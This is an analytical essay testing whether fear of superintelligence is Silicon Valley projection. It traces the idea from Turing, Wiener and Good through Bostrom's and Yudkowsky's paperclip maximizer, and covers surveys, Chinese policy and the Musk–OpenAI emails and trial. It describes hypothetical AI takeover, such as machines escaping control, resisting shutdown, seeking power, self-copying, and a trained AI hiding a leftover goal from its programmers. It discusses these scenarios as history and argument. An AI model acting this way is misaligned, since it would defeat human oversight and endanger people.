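Chiang asks why Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence as a machine that stops at nothing. He assumes that the fear is largely Silicon Valley's own, as do other critics. Newport, a computer scientist, describes AI that designs ever better AI as a trope that "Silicon Valley futurists" have been peddling since the 1960s, in a post from the autumn of 2026 titled *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He is right about the decade, but the idea came from a statistician working in Oxford, and the name "Silicon Valley" did not appear in print until 1971.

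### Warnings from before the startups

In 1863 Samuel Butler, who was raising sheep in New Zealand, wrote to a newspaper there that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its machines to prevent this.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave two warnings in talks in Britain in about 1951. Wilks quotes one of them in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). Turing said that a thinking machine might think better than people. Even if people could control it by switching it off when necessary, he expected the human species to "feel greatly humbled". He called the danger "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

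Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel. He expected opposition to such machines to come from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

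The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the worry a form that AI researchers still use. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) began with a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He took this as proof that a machine can produce something nobody put into it. He also warned that machines work so much faster than people that it may be too late to turn one off by the time anyone understands what it is doing. People therefore needed to be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

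Wiener wrote that a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while losing everything the country cared about, including its survival. He cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

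The bottle factory story closely resembles the paperclip story, and it involves a business. But the harm happens because the machine keeps making bottles regardless of profit. A company trying to make a profit would have noticed that nobody was buying them.

Wiener was also critical of big business. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, leader of the American car workers' union, to warn him about automation and offer his help. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he called government bureaus, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". He made this comparison 65 years before Doctorow did, and it did not make him less worried about actual machines.

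The idea that Newport attributes to Silicon Valley came from I. J. Good, who had been a statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he published it in 1965, while he was a researcher at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

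Good meant the proviso seriously. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he had said that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. But he was more hopeful than afraid. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

None of these men ran a technology company, and the general fear that machines will outthink people and escape their control is older than the startup. Chiang could still be right that a narrower fear, of a machine that grows without limit, is a projection of how startups behave. Turing imagined machines that supersede people, Wiener imagined machines that follow orders too literally, and Good imagined a brilliant inventor that might not be docile, but none of them described a machine that grows without limit.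 That idea became famous with the paperclip thought experiment.

### What the paperclips stood for

Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in his 2003 paper, which he wrote at Oxford. The first mention is in a list of ways in which artificial minds might differ from human ones. Just after warning that thinking of superintelligence in human terms is "a most fecund source of misconceptions", he says that its only goal might be to serve humanity, or that it might have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". The paperclips return later as the result of a programming mistake, and in neither passage does a company order them or anyone try to sell them.

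In the same paper, Bostrom also worries that developers might deliberately build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or the people who commissioned it. This danger fits Chiang's concerns much better, and it is very nearly his later argument about an obedient AI in the hands of ExxonMobil. Bostrom treated greedy owners as a separate problem from mistaken goals, which he illustrated with paperclips.

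The paper's tone isn't especially fearful either. It ends by recommending that people develop superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", because it could help prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with nanotechnology.

Bostrom may not have invented the paperclip example. Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon say in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page for AI alignment researchers, that Yudkowsky mentioned it first, on the Extropians' mailing list. An earlier wording, preserved in the edit history of *paperclip maximizer*, traced it to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003. The Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Their movement took shape in California in the late 1980s and had a strong libertarian streak. If the example began on their list, it came from people who shared some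 of the attitudes Chiang criticises, and that origin is better evidence for his suspicion than anything about Tesla or Uber.

The example itself has little to do with business, though. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines such a machine as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, it counts both how many paperclips exist and how long each one lasts. If there are n paperclips and they last t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ seconds, the value it tries to maximize is:

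U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

One paperclip that lasts a thousand hours is worth as much to the agent as a thousand paperclips that last an hour each. The formula does not include price, sales or market share. A stationery company benefits when customers lose their paperclips and buy more, but this agent would try to make every paperclip last until the end of the universe.

Yudkowsky has also complained that most people misunderstand how the machine gets its goal. In the popular story, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, because people gave the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people train a machine toward one goal and it ends up with another.

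Yudkowsky has described how this might happen. A company tries to train an AI to do something sensible, perhaps to obey orders safely. The AI learns what its trainers reward and what they do not want to hear. The programmers find and remove several bad goals but miss one. Once the AI is very powerful, it works out that it can best satisfy this leftover goal by filling space with some tiny molecular structure, which might happen to look like a paperclip. Yudkowsky considers that shape very improbable and uses it only as an example. He calls an AI that runs a paperclip factory a "silly idea". The editors of the wiki page now call the machine a squiggle maximizer, so that fewer readers will think of actual paperclips.

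This explanation deserves some caution because Multicore and colleagues present it as something Yudkowsky said after the popular version was already well known. Bostrom's text contributed to the confusion, since he refers to both a mistake in designing the goal and "paperclip manufacturing facilities". But neither man described a firm selling a product.

Limitless growth does not require a company, either. Chiang's own imagined mathematician, absorbed in abstract theorems, could want ever more computers. The wiki page gives a similar example of an AI that converts all available matter into processors to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

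### How the paperclips became a business

On 9 October 2017, two months before Chiang's essay, the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game based on Bostrom's paper. Two million people had played it by the time Lantz gave an interview quoted in 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*. The player is the AI, which at first makes paperclips one at a time, at the click of a button. A panel headed "Business" shows its funds, unsold stock, price per clip, public demand and level of marketing. The AI sells clips to buy wire, pays for machines that work on their own, commissions a catchy jingle and trades on the stock market.

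The AI also needs more computing power, which people will grant only if they trust it. It earns their trust through good works, such as world peace (12 points of trust) and a cure for male baldness (20 points). Eventually it crushes its competitors and gains a monopoly, then takes over the world with drones that hypnotise people. After that it turns the Earth into paperclips, and finally the rest of the universe, which has enough matter for about 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

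Much of the game's business theme came from its genre. In a clicker game, players click to make a number go up, then spend what they have earned on making it go up faster, and a shop is a convenient way to organise that. Vice's *this game about paperclips will make you ponder the apocalypse* observed that such games had long been about "hockey stick curves", the sudden steep growth that startup founders like to show investors. Lantz also knew the industry these games made fun of. GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* notes that he had co-founded a social game studio that Zynga, the company behind FarmVille, bought in 2011.

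Reviewers noticed the resemblance to capitalism at once. Rhizome's November 2017 review, *Bostrom's Basilisk*, called the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and credited the observation to others, so this reading was already circulating when Chiang wrote. The review also objected that Bostrom criticises the race to build AI but not the economic system behind it.

But Rhizome noted that players have to retrain themselves early in the game to pursue paperclips instead of wealth, which counts against the reading. Money is useful to the AI only while there are people to buy from and sell to. The later screens show factories, drones and grams of available matter but no funds or customers, and by then the player is acting as Bostrom's machine rather than running a company.

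Yudkowsky admired the game for nearly the opposite reason that reviewers did. He told Wired that it helped people understand being something "very, very, very not human". Lantz was interested in the players, who were intelligent yet spent hours doggedly pursuing an arbitrary goal.

The startup reading fits the first half of the game very well. It fits Musk's strawberry story fairly well, because his AI is given an ordinary commercial job and does far too much of it. It fits Bostrom's paper poorly and Yudkowsky's tiny squiggles hardly at all. Musk told his story months before the game came out, so he didn't get the business element from Lantz. More likely, both men gave the machine a commercial job to make an abstract idea easier to picture. Chiang's essay is a perceptive reading of these popular versions, but it doesn't explain why philosophers and mathematicians had worried about the machine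 in the first place.

### What researchers, executives and the public say

Researchers' worry is the hardest to attribute to running a company, although many of them work for one. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Others answered a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, which shows how rough these numbers are.

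Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Still, about 68% of all the researchers thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. But even if they were heavily overrepresented, several hundred specialists thought there was a substantial chance of catastrophe.

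AI experts who worry about catastrophic risks may not have got the idea from Bostrom or Omohundro, either. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many experts became concerned without knowing the central argument behind the paperclip story.

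Executives in general would be a good test of Chiang's claim, since most of them have to pursue growth and fight competitors. At a Yale summit in June 2023, 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola and Xerox, answered a question about whether AI could destroy humanity. CNN reported that 34% said it could in ten years and 8% in five, while 58% said it could never happen and they were not worried. So a large minority was alarmed, but running a big company had evidently not persuaded most of them of the danger. The poll is old by the standards of AI, and it covered only executives, so it cannot show whether they worry more than other people.

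For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in the United States, whom it found mainly through AI conferences. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Among the public, 51% were more concerned, compared with 15% of the experts. When Pew repeated the question with 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited.

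By this measure, the people closest to the technology worry about it least. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, and someone afraid of losing a job to a chatbot may never have thought about superintelligence. Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are fears about capitalism could well be true of many people Pew surveyed.

In mid-2025 YouGov found that 43% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute has an interest in such a result, and many respondents had probably not thought much about the subject before, but the gap between 64% and 5% is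 too wide for wording alone to explain.

Pew also asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries its question about daily life in 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50% each. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, even though a few enormous companies dominate the economy there. If fear of AI were mostly fear of corporations, we might expect South Koreans to be more worried.

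These polls show that the fear is not limited to an elite today, whether or not it once was, but they can't show where it came from. A person who told YouGov that AI might end the human race could have picked up the idea from Musk, from the Terminator films or from seeing a chatbot do half a day's work in a minute.

### Warnings from China

China also has ruthless technology companies, but some of its most prominent warnings about AI have come from scientists and officials. In March 2024 the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao met Bengio, Russell and other Western researchers in Beijing. They signed a joint statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. In May 2024 Yao and two other scholars at Tsinghua University, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, co-wrote an article in Science with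 Western colleagues, warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

The Chinese state has also warned of this risk, and its warning is harder to attribute to Western influence than that of these scientists, who had Western co-authors. In September 2024 the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. One risk it lists is that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. These behaviours are close to Omohundro's list of drives. A second version, in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to the framework's guiding principles.

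At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence without knowing that the brakes work. This is a mild warning, and he plainly wanted AI development to speed up. Chinese officials also have reasons to talk about safety that are unrelated to superintelligence, since rules on AI can serve censorship and China would like a say in writing the world's rules. Their statements are better evidence that the fear of superintelligence makes sense to people outside Silicon Valley than that anyone in Beijing is very worried about it.

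Alexander complains that stories like Chiang's are too easy to produce. For example, a defender of the projection thesis could argue that the Communist Party imagines losing control because it is obsessed with control, and that explanation is about as convincing as Chiang's.

### Tech leaders on both sides

AI company leaders have become more outspoken again. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him.

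The letter offers evidence for both sides. Most of its signers are employees who do not run companies, so they do not fit Chiang's picture of the billionaire who sees himself in the machine. But they belong to the industry and share its culture, and many own stock in their employers. Newport regards some of the worried employees as ideologues who are "far too weird" to act reasonably, and he thinks their commitment to superintelligence explains much of the labs' recklessness. He may be right about the recklessness, but to support his view that superintelligence is far off, he would need to defend his separate claims about the limits of language models.

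Several equally successful men have dismissed the danger:

- Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2017 that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". His position has since softened. In July 2025 he announced that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and he acknowledged that this would raise new safety concerns. In November 2026 his AI chief, Alexandr Wang, spoke up for keeping humans in charge.
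- Marc Andreessen, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and has no wants of its own.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.
- David Sacks wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no single model had improved itself so fast that it left the others behind. He was still attacking Amodei's proposals at the end of 2026.

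Zuckerberg alone might have been an exception to Chiang's account, but four tech leaders who don't fear superintelligence are harder to dismiss. Andreessen's whole business is finding startups that can grow exponentially, yet he is among the least frightened people in the industry. Differences in ruthlessness don't explain why some leaders are afraid and others aren't, though differences in personality or worldview may.

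The order of events also fits the projection thesis poorly. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and in 2011, when it was still a tiny startup, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 as a researcher at Google, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Neither man yet ran a large AI company, so running one cannot have caused his fear. Altman fits Chiang's argument better. He published his February 2015 warning before OpenAI existed, but he was already running Y Combinator, a firm that trains startups to grow as fast as they can.

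### Who made the fear famous

Billionaires did a great deal to promote the idea that superintelligence is dangerous, though they did not invent it. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, had been funding Yudkowsky's research institute for years. Rhizome calls Bostrom the "court philosopher" of DeepMind and of billionaires like Musk and Thiel. The label is unkind, but patrons do influence which philosophers become famous.

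A weaker version of Chiang's premise could still be true. Rich technologists could have worried about many possible disasters, and they may have focused on superintelligence because they found it easy to imagine a machine that wins every competition. Nobody has tested this. A historian could compare the causes that technology billionaires funded with those funded by equally rich people in shipping or property, to see whether their choices depended on their industry.

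Even if it did, the patrons' role would explain the fear's funding and publicity, and perhaps why so many people now picture the machine as a company, but not why Yao fears losing control of AI or why Wiener did. The patrons also could not have influenced Turing, who gave his warnings some twenty years before Musk was born.

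## Whether the fear is projection in the psychological sense

Chiang is one of several critics who attribute the fear of superintelligence to the character of the people who have it. The others blame different traits, and none of them relies on psychologists' experiments on projection.

### Male rivalry, intellectual rank and the wish to rise above others

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so a system can be highly intelligent without wanting to rule anyone. He traces despots' desire to rule to the natural selection that shaped human brains. He finds it telling that many people who predict disaster never imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems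 and with no wish to dominate.

The standard answer is that a machine could seek control without an urge to dominate, because control over resources, and over anyone who might switch it off, would help it reach almost any goal. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is also much the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is part of the argument that superintelligence is dangerous.

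Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) calls the paperclip story self-refuting. He argued that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would not put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand an order. The second point misses Bostrom's argument, since his machine could understand what people wanted and still pursue a different goal. The first is a reasonable hope about engineers, but in 2015 Pinker based it partly on slow progress, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage", and progress has since been much faster than he expected.

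He also says that humans evolved a taste for domination along with their intelligence because natural selection is inherently competitive. But developers can train AI through competition too. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a collection of emails, includes a June 2017 message to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. Sutskever was excited about self-play, in which AI agents learn by competing with each other. He wrote that it would push them to become more intelligent "without bound", and he described simulated ants that his team had trained to fight. An AI could therefore learn rivalry without having primate ancestors, though whether such training produces anything like a wish to dominate is an open question.

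Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks the fear has more to do with rank. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he traces a long history of people using intelligence to justify power. Aristotle argued that those with the most reason are natural masters and those without it are natural slaves. European colonisers used the same argument to justify taking other people's land. In the 1920s the psychologist Carl Brigham, who also created the SAT, the American college admission test, ranked races by their results on US Army intelligence tests. He later admitted that this analysis was baseless. Cave says this history makes it understandable that people expect intelligent machines to enslave them.

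He thinks this also explains why affluent white men have been the loudest voices on superintelligence. They have justified their position by claiming to be cleverer than everyone else, so if a machine is cleverer than they are, they must either give up their position to it or give up the belief that intelligence entitles anyone to power.

A man could escape the dilemma by giving up the belief and remaining afraid. People lock up their chickens at night without thinking that foxes have a right to them, and someone can likewise fear what a superintelligence could do without thinking it deserves to rule. The history Cave recounts also gives people outside the elite good reason to worry, though he suggests they might worry less because supposedly superior people already oppress them. Victorian writers justified the extermination of the Tasmanians by claiming that the Tasmanians had contributed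 nothing to civilisation, a precedent for what may happen when a more powerful group decides that a weaker one is of no use.

Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about digital culture, offers a third explanation in *Going Meta* (2022), based on his conversations with technology billionaires. He says these men want to rise a level above everyone else, as financiers do when they trade in bets on other people's bets, and as Zuckerberg did when he announced Meta as Facebook's user numbers peaked. Rushkoff concludes that they are "deathly afraid" of AI because they think it is the one thing that could rise above them.

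Rushkoff's evidence is mostly one anecdote. A man asked him to keep some comments about AI off the record, in case future AIs read Rushkoff's book and identified the man as an enemy. The request suggests that at least this man's fear was sincere, since comments kept off the record can't promote a product. It is much weaker evidence of why he was afraid. Zuckerberg, Rushkoff's main example of someone who wants to rise above other people, was for years one of the industry's calmest leaders about AI.

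Strictly speaking, only Pinker and Chiang describe projection. Both say that the fearful have given the machine traits of their own, though they disagree about whether those traits belong to men or to companies. Cave and Rushkoff describe a fear that a person may have simply because he has a position to lose, whatever his own character. Musk's case is little help in choosing between these accounts, because all of them fit a very rich, competitive man who is proud of his intellect and runs fast-growing companies.

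### Defensive and social projection

Psychologists use "projection" for two different things. In defensive projection, which Freud described, a person avoids admitting to a trait he dislikes in himself and sees it in other people. Social projection is the assumption that others are like oneself, whether the trait is good, bad or trivial. A man who loves jazz and overestimates how many of his neighbours love it too is projecting in the social sense, but he isn't hiding anything from himself.

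Evidence for defensive projection was poor for a long time. *Stereotypes Focus Defensive Projection* (Govorun, Fuegen and Payne, 2006) reports that many psychoanalysts assumed people were unaware of the traits they projected, but that a 1968 review by the psychologist David Holmes found no evidence for this. In the studies he reviewed, people projected only traits they knew they had. According to the summary of a later research grant, listed on the website Grantome, there was still "very little compelling empirical evidence" for defensive projection.

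In *A New Look at Defensive Projection* (1997), Newman, Duff and Baumeister proposed a simpler mechanism. People who fear they have a bad trait try not to think about it. Suppressed thoughts tend to come back, so the trait is on their minds when they see someone behave ambiguously, and they interpret the behaviour in terms of that trait. In one experiment, the researchers told participants that they had certain undesirable traits and asked them not to think about one of them. When the participants then judged another person, they gave that person higher ratings on the trait they had been suppressing.

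Baumeister, Dale and Sommer reviewed the research on seven of Freud's defence mechanisms in 1998. They accepted that people project, but suspected that projection was a by-product of trying to suppress a thought and did not itself protect the person projecting.

In *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function*, Schimel, Greenberg and Martens (2003) tested whether people defend themselves against a feared trait by seeing it in others. In the first experiment, they told some participants that they had a lot of repressed anger and others that they had little, then let some of them rate an ambiguous person on anger. Those who had been told they were angry rated this person as especially angry. They then completed word fragments with fewer angry words than the other groups did, as if anger were no longer on their minds. In the second experiment, participants who were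 told they were dishonest, and who had a chance to rate someone else on dishonesty, then described themselves as especially honest. In these laboratory experiments, projection seemed to make people feel better about themselves, at least for a few minutes.

Govorun and colleagues concluded that people project a trait most easily onto a group that already has a reputation for it. They asked 132 students to write about a success or a failure, either at an intellectual task or at leading other people, and then to list the traits in the common stereotype of sorority women. Students who had written about an intellectual failure thought of words such as "ditzy" sooner than the others did, and those who had written about a failure to lead thought sooner of traits that suggest poor leadership.

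Social projection is better established, but it depends heavily on who the other people are. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) combined the results of earlier studies that compared people's descriptions of themselves with their descriptions of groups. *They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008) gives the main figures. Across 48 studies, the average correlation was 0.46 when people described a group they belonged to and 0.13 when they described one they didn't, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Squaring these correlations shows that the two sets of ratings shared about 21% of their variation for people's own groups and less than 2% for other groups.

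Riketta and Sacramento also ran two experiments on how people see other groups, the first with 49 German students and imaginary workgroups, the second with real psychology departments at two universities. They led participants to believe that their own group was either cooperating or competing with the other one. In both, participants saw the other group as more like themselves when they thought the groups were cooperating. In an earlier study, students who perceived strong conflict with another group described it as the opposite of themselves.

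### Which kind Chiang's argument needs

Chiang says that technologists cannot see moderation as a virtue and did not object to stopping at nothing when they were the ones doing it. If so, they have no reason to hide their ruthlessness from themselves. Experiments on defensive projection begin by threatening people with the suggestion that they have a trait they don't want, such as dishonesty, but a founder who is proud of crushing his competitors would not feel threatened to hear that he does it. Chiang's argument therefore depends on social projection, in which people who would stop at nothing assume that a very capable machine would do the same.

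Alexander had defensive projection in mind when he replied to Chiang. His warning about amateur therapists applies to anyone who claims to know what Musk is hiding from himself. It applies less well to the claim that Musk assumes others are like him, because that assumption is an ordinary mistake and attributing it to him does not require a theory of his unconscious.

Doctorow's version is different, because his captains of industry are afraid of their own businesses and move the fear onto computers. Freud called this displacement, the shifting of a feeling from its real object to a safer one. A 1998 review by Baumeister, Dale and Sommer found that moods carry over from one situation to the next, but found little sign that people redirect a feeling in the way Freud supposed.

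So Chiang's argument depends on the better-established kind of projection, but the research on that kind doesn't support him. People project weakly onto outsiders and even less onto competitors, and a machine that might take over the world would be an extremely threatening competitor. We might therefore expect a ruthless founder to describe the machine as unlike himself.

That may not follow from studies in which people judged other people. Nobody has met a superintelligence, and someone who knows nothing about a target may have only himself as a guide. A founder may also see the machine as part of his own group because he thinks of it as his creation. The experiments on defensive and social projection described here did not use a machine as the target, so they do not show that tech leaders project onto AI in either sense.

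The work on stereotypes supports the critics slightly more. Films have given intelligent machines a reputation for ruthlessness, which would make them an easy target for projection by a businessman uneasy about his own conduct. But in that case the idea that machines are ruthless would have come from the stereotype, and his own character would explain only why he kept thinking about it.

Social projection can also be a sensible way to guess what others are like. Robbins and Krueger treat it as a rule of thumb for reasoning from one case to others, and it often works because people are alike in many ways. Whether it works for AI depends on how much AI systems have in common with the people who build them.

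### What surveys of tech leaders found

Researchers have used surveys and public statements to test some of Chiang's claims about what people in the technology industry believe. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) reports a survey of technology entrepreneurs' political views and compares them with those of other groups, including campaign donors. The entrepreneurs tended to support redistribution, liberal social policies and open trade, but they opposed regulation of business, a combination that is rare among rich Americans.

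The survey supports part of Chiang's description. Founders' dislike of regulation fits his claim that people in technology have resisted outside control since the 1990s. But their support for redistribution doesn't fit his picture of them as followers of Ayn Rand, who generally regard taxing the rich to help the poor as theft. The typical founder in the survey seems to think the government should redistribute money but leave companies alone, whereas the strawberry machine would not share anything.

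Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A Class for Itself?*, studied the tweets and charity websites of the 100 richest people in technology. Using automated text analysis, they found that this group expressed a more meritocratic view of the world than American Twitter users in general. The group often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than other very rich people. Its attitude to democracy was inconsistent.

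The result on merit fits Cave's account, since people who think ability should determine rank may be especially disturbed by a machine more able than they are. But tweets are public statements, and a billionaire's staff may write some of them. Both studies cover politics and values, but neither links these to what the same people fear about AI. A survey of founders about their business methods and superintelligence would be much more useful than either study.

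### The emails about an AI dictatorship

The most revealing evidence about particular leaders is in their private emails, many of which became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its website and blacked out some passages, so its collection presents only its side of the dispute. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the most important message from the court documents.

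In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence that the two men agreed to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies run by Google's founders and by Zuckerberg. OpenAI's founders openly expressed fear of both a powerful company and a powerful machine, which counts against Doctorow's version of the thesis.

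By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars and probably a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted to run the company. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He imagined having a quarter of the influence on a board of perhaps 16 people.

On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk and Altman a long email headed "Honest Thoughts". They said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI, or artificial general intelligence. They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, but said that the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator himself if he chose to. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown that absolute control was "extremely important" to him.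 Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

Of all the evidence, this comes closest to defensive projection. Musk suspected a rival of an ambition that he denied having himself, and two colleagues told him that he was showing it. But a simpler explanation is that the fear caused the ambition, since believing that Hassabis might seize control of the world would have given Musk a reason to want control himself. He also had ordinary grounds for worrying about DeepMind, which belonged to Google and was well ahead of OpenAI. And the dictator in these emails is a person who owns an AI, so Musk's suspicion of Hassabis does little to explain why he expected an AI to cover the Earth with strawberries.

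The email, sent three months before Chiang's essay appeared, also counts against the idea that these leaders lacked insight in Chiang's sense. In it, Sutskever and Brockman objected to letting Tesla buy a chip company on OpenAI's behalf, because Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholders' returns, which was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". They admitted that they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their own decisions, which was why they had not challenged Musk sooner. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

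The founders' insight did not keep OpenAI a pure non-profit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI to a for-profit company without Musk. OpenAI says he meant that it would be wrong to accept Musk's conditions and then go back on them, which the founders never did. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March 2019. The founders understood the pressure of money quite well and still gave way to much of it, so they lacked a strong enough reason to resist.

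Other messages suggest that the fear was real. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a race. Executives who had invented the danger for the public would have had little reason to raise it with each other. In the same message Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he had also noticed that being the careful company was useful.

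### What the 2026 trial added

The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Altman testified on 12 May that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for complete control. Musk had said that he wanted it only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). By Altman's account, reported in Fortune (2026), the other founders asked Musk who would take over if he died, and he answered that control of OpenAI should perhaps pass to his children.

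Musk described himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said he had accepted the need for a for-profit arm but wanted its profits limited and expected it to close once someone achieved AGI. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports.

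The verdict does not establish which man was sincere. The testimony is weaker evidence than the emails, because Altman was recalling a nine-year-old conversation with Musk, who was now his competitor and was suing him. It matches the emails on how much Musk wanted control, but that also has a more ordinary explanation than projection. By OpenAI's account, Musk said at the time that he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past.

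### Leaders who noticed the resemblance

Stross called Musk "mirror-blind" in December 2017. Nine months later, on Joe Rogan's podcast, Musk described a company as a "cybernetic collective" of people and machines, which is close to Stross's idea of slow AI. A person can say this about companies in general without thinking of their own, and in 2017 Musk was wary of Google's power over AI while seeking a great deal of that power himself. But he had noticed the resemblance between companies and AI, so it could have influenced him consciously.

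Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He listed AI companies among those who might use powerful AI to seize power, and acknowledged that this was awkward to say as the head of one. A critic might answer that admitting a fault is a good way to avoid correcting it, and his company's conduct is better evidence than his essay of whether he is doing that.

These statements are a problem for the view that tech leaders cannot see what their companies are like, but less of one for the projection thesis. Holmes found evidence of projection only when people knew they had the trait, and social projection does not require people to be unaware of it. Musk could know how ruthless he was and still assume that a machine would be the same.

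### What would count for and against the thesis

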